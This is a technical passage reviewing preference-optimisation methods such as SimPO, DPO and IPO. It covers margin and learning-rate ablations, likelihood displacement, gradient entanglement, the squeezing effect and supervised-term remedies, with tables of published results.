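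### Removing γ or length normalisation

Meng and colleagues removed each part of SimPO in turn and also added each one to DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
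| DPO with γ | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Setting γ to zero lowered Mistral-Base's score by 4.7 points and Mistral-Instruct's by only 1.2, which is within the noise. (The paper gives standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.4 points for the two models' raw win rates.) Mistral-Instruct had hardly any margin to remove, since its threshold fell only from 0.12 to zero, while Mistral-Base's fell from 0.8. Mistral-Instruct's tuned γ of 0.3 was also the smallest value in the search, which suggests that larger margins didn't help it.

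Removing length normalisation lowered the win rate more, by 9.6 points on Mistral-Base and 13.0 on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues found that the models produced long, repetitive text. But length alone can't explain the loss of quality, because the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 became about a quarter longer on Mistral-Base and 6% shorter on Mistral-Instruct.

A badly scaled β could be part of the explanation. If β stayed at 2 or 2.5 after the division by length was removed, each nat in a 200-token answer counted 200 times as much. Results for Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) make this less likely to be the full explanation. CPO also uses summed log-probabilities without a reference model, and adds a term that imitates the preferred response. Meng and colleagues tuned its β between 0.01 and 0.1, a sensible range for sums, and CPO still reached only 9.8% on Mistral-Base and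 23.8% on Mistral-Instruct.

Adding length normalisation to DPO brought it within half a point of SimPO on Mistral-Base, so keeping the reference model did little harm there. On Mistral-Instruct, the same change lowered DPO's score by 5.1 points. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since the Mistral-Base pairs have a strong length bias and the Mistral-Instruct pairs have responses of similar length. Adding γ to DPO helped neither model, probably because DPO already has a margin for each pair.

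### What happens as γ rises

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Base with SimPO at a range of γ values. As γ increased, the model ranked a growing share of held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. A developer who chose γ by ranking accuracy would therefore have picked too large a value. Larger margins also lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

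The decline can become a collapse. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on "low-gap" data, where the two responses are close in quality, and on "high-gap" data, where they differ greatly. They used a small β for the low-gap data and a large β for the high-gap data, following the β-DPO results. GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Data | β | γ | Threshold γ/β | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
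| Low-gap | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| Low-gap | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 46.9% |
| Low-gap | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.2% |
| High-gap | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 30.2% |
| High-gap | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 30.7% |
| High-gap | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 31.5% |

A threshold of 3 is extreme because it corresponds to a probability ratio of about 20 per token. Since no probability exceeds 1, the rejected response's tokens would need an average probability below 5%. Similar responses often share many tokens, which leaves few places to create such a difference. Fan and colleagues argue from this overlap that low-gap data need a smaller γ. But tripling γ from 1 to 3 lowered the score by only 2.5 points, even though the threshold was then almost twice the largest that Meng and colleagues published. The collapse came at a threshold somewhere between 1.5 and 3.

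Fan and colleagues also conclude that γ matters much more on low-gap data than on high-gap data. Their experiment can't establish this, because β differs between the two rows. The highest threshold for high-gap data, 0.6, is about the same as the lowest for low-gap data, so the runs don't show whether high-gap training would also collapse at a threshold of 3.

Setting the margin too high can cause the same problem in other losses. Fan and colleagues' own loss sets a target for the relative gap between the two responses. When they raised that target too high on one Llama 3 dataset, the model produced repetitive text and its length-controlled win rate fell from 57.5% to 19.2%.

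### How β filters out well-separated pairs

Fan and colleagues describe β as a filter as well as a scaling factor, because a large β leaves well-separated pairs with almost no gradient. Their analysis leaves out the target margin γ, but γ changes the result considerably. The table shows the size of a pair's gradient as a share of its maximum, with and without the margin.

| Per-token gap $d$ | β = 2, γ = 0 | β = 2, γ = 1.6 | β = 10, γ = 0 | β = 10, γ = 3 |
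|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.007 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.40 | about 0 | about 0.001 |

At β = 2 without a margin, a pair with a gap of 0.5 has more than a third of the influence of a misordered pair with a gap of −0.5. At β = 10 the share falls below 1%, and adding γ = 3 brings it back to about 12%. Raising β therefore reduces the influence of well-separated pairs, and adding γ partly restores it. For pairs far beyond the threshold, γ multiplies the gradient by about $e^\gamma$, which is 5 at γ = 1.6 and 20 at γ = 3.

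Fan and colleagues use this to explain the β-DPO experiment, in which a small β worked better for pairs of responses similar in quality and a large β for pairs very different in quality. In their account, most low-gap pairs lie near the middle of the distribution, where a small β weights them evenly. High-gap data contain more badly misordered pairs, which need strong updates, and more pairs that the model already separates well and can do without. A large β gives more weight to the misordered pairs and less to the well-separated ones, but it also gives more weight to mislabelled pairs.

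Their own measurements don't fit the account very well. They classify a dataset as low-gap if a strong reward model labelled it, because such a model can distinguish responses of similar quality. They expect the starting model's gaps to be more concentrated in low-gap data. For Llama 3, however, the spread is nearly the same in both datasets, with the middle 98% of scaled gaps running from −0.51 to 0.64 in the low-gap one and from −0.54 to 0.60 in the high-gap one. The Mistral dataset has the narrowest spread of the four, but they class it as high-gap. The filtering effect follows directly from the formula, but using the labeller's strength to predict which β will work is much more speculative.

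### Collapse and the learning rate

A small or zero γ doesn't prevent failure if the learning rate is too high. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia-1B on the TL;DR summaries with SimPO at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works for DPO on the same task. All five runs, with γ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, overoptimised. The log-probabilities of the training responses fell extremely far, and larger margins made this worse. At $2 \times 10^{-7}$, SimPO trained well with all four margins they tested, from 0 to 1. Each setting had only one run, but random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain a failure at every margin.

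SimPO's developers call the learning rate the most critical setting. They warn that a large rate, such as $10^{-5}$, can make a model produce incoherent sentences or completely repetitive responses. The highest rate in their search was $10^{-6}$.

Training can also damage a model well before its text breaks down. After users reported that the released Llama 3 models had lost ability on other tasks, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at lower learning rates. They tested each model on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, without worked examples.

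| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| $10^{-6}$ (released model) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Doubling the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.1 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 19.6. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have chosen the model with the largest loss on GSM8K. By contrast, Gemma-2-9B's AlpacaEval 2 score stayed between 71.0% and 72.4% at rates from $6 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, and its GSM8K score never fell below the original 87.4%. Meng and colleagues don't know why the two models differ.

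The learning rate also makes it harder to conclude that the target margin harms factual accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 pairs using SimPO with γ = 1.0, then asked it 22,267 factual questions. Accuracy fell from 47.8% to 45.4%, compared with 47.1% after DPO. Confident errors, meaning wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, rose from 1,615 to 1,687. The researchers attribute these results to SimPO's constant margin and lack of a reference model.

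But the experiment tested only one γ, and under the same training conditions as DPO, which may not have suited SimPO. In this experiment, SimPO made the model wrong more often, but confident errors made up 13.9% of all errors both before and after, so the model was no more likely to be confident when it was wrong.

### How much γ matters

SimPO's developers say that a well-tuned γ gives a modest improvement and is less critical than the other settings. That seems right for moderate values of γ. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing the learning rate moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 15 points, about three times the largest loss from removing γ. On Pythia-1B, no choice of γ could make up for a learning rate that was too high. The evidence that β matters more than γ is weaker, because the successful move to β = 10 also involved a new γ and better labels.

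In two cases, though, the effect of γ was more than modest. The 4.7 points it added on Mistral-Base made up most of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO. In the Pythia-2.8B test, changing γ alone cut the win rate from 49.5% to 3.2%. Developers can reasonably tune γ last, provided they take β into account and keep γ/β moderate.

The developers now recommend tuning the ratio γ/β, with values of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4. Their four original settings all fall outside that range, though the later run used 0.3. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) lists a SimPO search with β at 2.5, 5 and 10 and γ from 0.3 to 1.0, which gives ratios between 0.03 and 0.4. That range excludes the ratio of 0.8 that worked best for Mistral-Base.

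Tuning the ratio γ/β also makes a sweep over β easier to interpret. With γ fixed at 1.6, raising β from 2 to 10 sharpens the threshold and moves it from 0.8 to 0.16, so a change in win rate could come from either effect. Raising γ to 8 at the same time would keep the threshold at 0.8 and change only its sharpness and the scale of the gradient.

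## Likelihood displacement: why preferred answers can become less probable

Preference training can make preferred responses less probable. SimPO's developers saw this as they raised γ, and it also happens under DPO and IPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it *likelihood displacement*, which they define as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. β and γ affect the size of the displacement, but for a single pair they can't reverse its direction.

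### How the gap can widen while both probabilities fall

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the training pair has "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one. The table gives the starting probabilities and two possible results of training.

| | Before training | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
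| "Yes" (not in the pair) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| "No" divided by "Never" | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.642 | 0.642 |

Both results have the same DPO loss because "No" is 17 times as probable as "Never" in each, so the log-ratio gap Δ is 1.04. But in result B, "No" has lost almost two thirds of its probability, and the model now usually gives the opposite answer. Probabilities add up to one, so any combined probability the two responses lose must go to other responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the rejected response has a probability of zero and the loss is at its minimum, however improbable the preferred response has become.

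### Experiments with a single prompt

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interactions among many examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether it can occur without any of these. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a given statement. After a short SFT stage on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt, with one token as the preferred response and another as the rejected response. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

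| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
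| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. The size of the fall in the preferred response's probability doesn't show which kind it is. In the largest fall, 0.96 for Llama-3-8B, most of the lost probability moved from "Yes" to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the fall was smaller, but the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

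The results were similar with IPO and with base models that had no SFT stage. Displacement therefore doesn't depend on SFT or on having many examples. But training on one prompt is artificial, so these experiments can't show how severe displacement is in an ordinary run.

### A model trained to refuse

Razin and colleagues then tested a more realistic setting, using unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety test. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every request. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both responses had the same label, a separate ranking model chose between them. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

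The training was meant to increase refusals, but it lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the models were mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another, much as they had learned to prefer "No" to "Never".

Some pairs did reward compliance, because the ranking model still had to choose a preferred response when neither was a refusal. Those pairs can't explain the whole result, since training only on pairs of two refusals also lowered the refusal rate. DPO does not always cause such a drop. When the researchers used responses written by a variety of other models and labelled by people, the preferred responses became more probable and refusals did not decline.

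### When displacement is harmless

DPO often improves how well models follow instructions, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found more direct evidence in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's 7-billion- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and tried six values of each loss's constant. During training, they tracked the log-probability of preferred responses in validation data. They also used a reward model to estimate how often each model's answers would beat those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

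Models that gave the preferred responses a higher log-probability did not reliably produce better answers. A quadratic curve fitted the relationship between log-probability and answer quality with about 25% less error than a straight line, which suggests that answers were best at an intermediate log-probability. Models that gave the preferred responses a high probability remembered facts better, while models that gave them a slightly lower probability produced more varied text and did better on new prompts.

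Shi and colleagues propose two signs that displacement has gone too far, based on the ten most likely next tokens. One is a fall in their entropy, which suggests that other tokens are becoming more likely than those of the preferred response. The other is a fall in their combined probability, which makes the output more random and can make a model switch between languages. A reward model judged the answers, so the results depend on how well it reflects human preferences.

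### Why similar responses are at risk

Razin and colleagues explain displacement using a language model's internal vectors. The model converts the text so far into a vector $h$, called a hidden embedding, and has a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$ in its vocabulary. The token's score is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, and tokens with higher scores are more probable.

For a pair of one-token responses, DPO widens the difference between the two scores by moving $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$. This changes the score of every other token as well, in proportion to

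$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle$$

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, with "No" at (−1, 0.2), "Never" at (−2, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 0.2), which points towards "Yes". Adding this vector to $h$ changes the scores by −0.96 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". Applying these changes to the starting probabilities in the first table produces result B.

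The vectors for "No" and "Never" mostly share a negative meaning, and subtracting one from the other removes much of it. The remainder may have little to do with the preferred answer, or may point in the opposite direction.

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position also matter. Razin and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which training can change every hidden embedding freely. They found that displacement tends to be worse when the two responses have similar embeddings. The exact formula has a coefficient for each pair of positions. Most of these coefficients were positive in the models they examined, so they set them all to 1. The result is the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

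$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

The model predicts each token of a response from a hidden embedding. $H_w$ is the sum of these embeddings over the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the sum over the rejected response. A higher score predicts more displacement.

To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in a dataset by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, one with the lowest scores, three around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and one with the highest scores. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each subset separately, with three runs per subset. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement for all three models. Preferred responses became much less probable after training on the highest-scoring pairs and more probable after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Results were similar on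 another dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO.

Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: the edit distance between the responses (how many changes turn one into the other) and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings.

Response length may account for some of the score's success. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the CHES score just by adding positive terms. The highest-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses, and neither of the simpler measures was a plain difference in length. But length can't fully explain the score's success, because in the refusal experiment, a length-corrected version still tended to rank pairs of two refusals, or two compliant answers, above mixed pairs.

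### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar condition without assuming anything about embeddings. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. If δ denotes the change from that step and η is the learning rate, then

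$$\delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Each response's change depends on the other's gradient through the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, which is large when the same parameter changes would raise both responses. Yuan and colleagues call this *gradient entanglement*.

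The preferred response becomes less probable when the inner product of the two gradients exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 2.25$ and the inner product is 1.2, the preferred response's log-probability changes by −0.2$C$ and the rejected one's by −1.05$C$. The gap grows by 0.85$C$, so the loss improves even though both probabilities fall. If the two gradients swapped sizes, both probabilities would rise. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns when training on the TL;DR summaries, but they often found that the rejected response's gradient was larger, which favours a joint fall.

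The overlap between gradients comes largely from shared tokens. Yuan and colleagues analysed two responses that differ by one word in the middle. To a first approximation, DPO leaves the tokens before that word unchanged and makes the preferred word more probable. It makes the shared tokens after that word less probable if the model assigns them higher probability after the preferred word than after the rejected one. The total fall in probability is therefore larger when the shared ending is longer.

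One experiment on likelihood displacement trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", training made the preferred response more probable. When the same word or phrase was added to the end of both responses, training made the preferred response less probable, and its probability fell further when the addition was longer.

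This seems to contradict Razin and colleagues, who found displacement with single-token responses. Which part of the model changes could explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues prove their single-token result for a model in which only the token vectors $W$ can change. That change always helps the preferred token when the hidden embedding is fixed. Razin and colleagues let the hidden embedding move as well, which can make the preferred token less probable. (GPT-2's hidden embeddings could presumably move too, but "Positive" and "Negative" are opposites, so their vectors may have suited DPO.)

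The two papers also differ on edit distance. Edit distance describes the overlap well when responses differ by one word, but it is much less informative for UltraFeedback pairs, which usually have different wording throughout.

### The squeezing effect

Pushing down a response that is already improbable can do further damage, called the *squeezing effect*. When gradient descent lowers a token's log-probability, it raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so likely tokens gain the most. The table shows one such step, at a learning rate of 1, for a position with three possible tokens.

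| Token | Rejected token is unlikely | Rejected token is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable alternative | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.30 → 0.44 |
| Less probable alternative | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.10 → 0.12 |
| Rejected token | 0.02 → 0.003 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

In the first case, the less probable alternative loses half its probability, although the loss function did not target it. If it is part of a good answer, that answer also becomes less probable. In the second case, the rejected token loses enough probability for both alternatives to gain.

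DPO also pushes up the preferred token. If both tokens follow exactly the same text, the effects on the alternatives' scores cancel. Once the two responses diverge, each token follows different text, so the effects cancel only partly.

DPO experiments on small language models (Pythia and Qwen1.5, at most 2.8 billion parameters) largely match this account. Preferred responses, rejected responses and rewordings of both all became less probable, while the log-probability of the most probable token at each position, summed over the response, rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. When probability concentrates this much on the top tokens, the model can easily start repeating phrases.

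A model in training is more likely to give low probability to rejected responses from people or other models than to those it wrote itself. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in a toy network with four prompts and ten responses. The preferred responses became more probable at first, then less probable as probability moved to responses outside the data. The effect was mildest when both responses in a pair started with a fairly high probability.

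They then trained Baichuan2 models on maths problems and had GPT-4 grade the solutions. For the 13-billion-parameter model, training on pairs of its own solutions raised the share of solutions given full marks from 32.2% to 37.1%, while training on pairs from other sources lowered it to 26.8%. The 33-billion-parameter model started at 44.5% and improved with both kinds of pairs, to 47.5% with its own solutions and 46.6% with the others. The pairs from other sources may also have differed in quality, so probability alone may not explain the 13-billion-parameter result.

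Yan and colleagues attribute the late fall partly to a gradient that grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. The gradient with respect to the probability does grow this way, but the parameter updates depend on the gradients with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities, which are always equal in size, at βσ(−βΔ). Overlap between the responses, which they also mention, is a better explanation.

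### Where the explanations agree

All three explanations attribute displacement to lowering the rejected response's probability, which affects other responses because they share the model's parameters. CHES and gradient entanglement use almost the same calculation. The CHES score is $\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$, and under gradient entanglement the preferred response becomes less probable when $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_w\|^2$ is positive. CHES replaces the gradients with hidden embeddings, which take little compute.

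The squeezing effect suggests that training is also risky when the rejected response is improbable, not only when it resembles the preferred one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon, while *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes a fall in both responses' probabilities from the concentration of probability on a few confident outputs. The distinction is useful when choosing data because sampling both responses from the model being trained should reduce squeezing but can also produce very similar pairs. In the refusal experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated both responses in each pair, and training still cut its refusal rate by more than half.

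### What β and γ can change

The entanglement formulas show what β can do. For one pair, the change in the preferred response's log-probability is

$$\delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

The factor in front of the bracket is positive for every positive β, and the bracket depends on the model and the two responses but not on β. So if the preferred response is becoming less probable at some point in training, changing β at that moment affects how fast its probability falls but does not make it rise.

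With a single pair and very small steps of plain gradient descent, the model follows the same path for every β. β determines only how fast and how far it goes. Under Kruzhilov's stopping rule with a threshold of 0.0006, a pair stalls at a gap of 51 when β is 0.1 and at 275 when β is 0.01. In the numerical example above, the preferred response's log-probability fell by 0.2 for every 0.85 by which the gap widened. If that ratio stayed constant, the log-probability would have fallen by 12 at the first stopping point and by 65 at the second. The ratio would change in practice, but a β that lets the gap grow further also allows more displacement.

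In SimPO, the factor in front is ηβσ(γ − β$d$), where $d$ is the per-token gap. It is positive too, so γ can't reverse the direction either. Applying the same stopping rule, with $s$ as the threshold, gives

$$d^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\gamma + \log\left(\frac{\beta}{s} - 1\right)\right]$$

At β = 2, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 0.5 to the per-token log-probability gap at which training stalls. For two 200-token responses, the difference in their total log-probabilities therefore has to grow by another 100. If the preferred response is already losing probability, a larger γ makes the decline last longer.

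IPO is different because the factor that scales its gradient changes sign when a pair's margin crosses the target of 1/(2τ). If the margin lies between the targets set by two values of τ, the choice between those values therefore determines whether the preferred response's probability rises or falls.

When training on many pairs, β can change whether an individual response becomes more or less probable, because it changes how much each pair counts. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step on a single pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one. The paper calls this "semantic spillover" and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement. Spillover could also be harmful if, for example, one pair's preferred response resembles another pair's rejected response.

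Suppose pair A has a gap of +20, and its update raises the log-probability of its preferred response by 1 per unit of weight. Pair B has a gap of −20, and its update lowers the log-probability of that same response by 0.5 per unit of weight. At β = 0.01, B weighs 1.2 times as much as A, so the response's log-probability rises by about 0.4 per unit of A's weight. At β = 0.1, B weighs 7.4 times as much, so the log-probability falls by about 2.7 per unit of A's weight. Changing γ in SimPO can have the same effect, because it alters the relative weights of pairs with different gaps.

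These weights matter for squeezing too. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well. Their gradients should be small, but DPO often doesn't shrink them enough. A small β or, in SimPO, a large γ makes this worse, because these pairs then keep more of their gradient and continue to lower the probability of responses that are already improbable.

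### How dividing by length changes the direction

SimPO's length normalisation can reverse the direction even for a single pair. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length gives the two gradients different weights, so the preferred response's change becomes

$$\delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)\left(\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{|y_w|} - \frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{|y_l|}\right)$$

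Under SimPO, the preferred response becomes less probable only if the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$ multiplied by $|y_l|/|y_w|$. In the earlier example, $\|g_w\|^2$ was 1 and the inner product was 1.2, so the preferred response lost probability under DPO. If the rejected response is 50% longer than the preferred one, the threshold rises to 1.5 and the preferred response gains probability. If the rejected response is a third shorter, the threshold drops to 0.67 and the preferred response's probability falls faster relative to its own gradient.

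SimPO's division by response length helps in the cases where DPO is most prone to likelihood displacement. Longer responses tend to have larger gradients, and the pairs with the highest CHES scores often had longer rejected responses. When the preferred response is longer, DPO is more likely to raise both probabilities, and SimPO's division makes it easier for the rejected response's probability to fall.

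Length normalisation doesn't fully prevent displacement. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the TL;DR summaries with SimPO, the average log-probability per token fell for both preferred and rejected responses, as it did with a version of IPO that averages over tokens. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) makes the same criticism of SimPO, whose loss controls the gap between preferred and rejected responses but not the probability of either. The paper's own loss limited the fall in a comparison on Llama-3-Base.

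### Displacement measured at different settings

Experiments on γ agree with the formula. A larger γ lowered the log-probability of preferred responses in the SimPO runs on Mistral-Base and made it fall further on Pythia-1B.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, found that preferred responses lost more log-probability as γ increased in a loss related to SimPO. This loss keeps SimPO's β and γ but rewards a response for how evenly its information is spread across tokens, rather than for its average log-probability. They held β at 10 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2.5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the comparison isolates γ. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge.

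| γ/β | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8 | 19.2 |
| 0.1 | 58.6 | 34.3 |
| 0.3 | 63.2 | 32.6 |
| 0.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| 0.7 | 60.4 | 21.9 |
| 0.9 | 62.4 | 25.8 |
| 1.1 | 59.4 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 | 59.6 | 26.4 |

The Llama scores differ by less than 5 points across a thirteenfold range of γ, and Li and Xu give an error of about 2.5 points either way. The extra displacement was close to harmless for that model. Mistral scored lower at most of the larger values, though the decline wasn't steady, and at a ratio of 0.7 its average answer grew from about 1,500 tokens to 4,229. It had trained on responses written by Llama, which may have been less probable under Mistral and so more prone to squeezing. These ratios aren't comparable with SimPO's because γ applies to a different quantity.

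The evidence on β is less direct. Shi and colleagues tried six values of β in DPO, but their main analysis relates log-probability to answer quality rather than to β. Kruzhilov's sweep measured the log-ratio gap and KL, neither of which shows whether the preferred responses became more or less probable. The mean gap of 75 that Kruzhilov found at β = 0.01 could arise if the preferred response's log-probability rose by 10 and the rejected one's fell by 65, or if they fell by 30 and 105. SimPO's developers measured KL on preferred responses, which doesn't show the direction of the change either.

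Developers can check whether preferred responses became more or less probable in their own DPO runs from those responses' average implicit reward in the training logs. A negative value means their average log-probability has fallen, and dividing the value by β gives the size of that fall.

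## Ways to keep preferred answers probable

For a single pair, neither β nor γ can turn a fall in the preferred response's probability into a rise, so developers who want to prevent displacement have to change something else. They can alter the loss so that each update does more to raise the preferred response's probability or less to lower the rejected one's. They can also remove the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Each remedy adds a constant to set. The altered losses keep preferred responses probable, but the evidence that this improves a model's answers is mixed.

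### Adding a supervised term

The usual remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred response, as the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron did:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The weight λ sets how strongly the model imitates the preferred response while it learns the preference. Razin and colleagues proved that the new term adds $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$, which is never negative, to the preferred response's rate of change. One small step of plain gradient descent therefore changes its log-probability by about

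$$\eta\Big[\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big) + \lambda\|g_w\|^2\Big]$$

The example pair in the previous section had $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 2.25$ and $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle = 1.2$. The table shows the first update on that pair at β = 0.1, with each change in log-probability divided by the learning rate.

| λ | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap Δ |
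|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | −0.0100 | −0.0525 | +0.0425 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −0.0405 | +0.0405 |
| 0.05 | +0.0400 | +0.0075 | +0.0325 |
| 0.5 | +0.4900 | +0.5475 | −0.0575 |

The preferred response stops losing probability when λ reaches 0.01. In general, it stops when

$$\lambda = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\left(\frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{\|g_w\|^2} - 1\right)$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the gap Δ widens, because the DPO gradient fades while the supervised gradient does not depend on Δ. At λ = 0.005, the preferred response loses probability until the gap reaches 11 and then starts to recover, if the sizes and overlap of the gradients stay the same. A λ that is too small may therefore allow a long decline before the recovery.

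If λ is too large, the model mostly learns to imitate the preferred response. Because the two responses' gradients overlap, raising the preferred response's probability also raises the rejected one's. In the example, the rejected response gains probability at λ = 0.05, and at λ = 0.5 it gains more than the preferred response does, which undoes the preference.

A good λ also depends on the scale of the preference loss. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the initial DPO gradient ten times smaller, so the same λ gives the supervised term ten times as much relative weight. IPO needs a far larger λ because its gradient starts at 1/τ. Razin and colleagues searched λ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for DPO at β = 0.1, but 10, 100 and 1,000 for IPO at τ = 0.01. Averaging the supervised term over tokens while summing DPO's log-probabilities also changes the scale. For a 200-token response, λ would have to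 be 2 to have the same effect as 0.01 with a summed supervised term.

### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive penalises the model only when the preferred response is less probable than it was under the reference model. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), its developers wanted to protect preferred responses in pairs that differ by only a few edits. With a constant κ for the size of the penalty, the loss is

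$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta - \kappa\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

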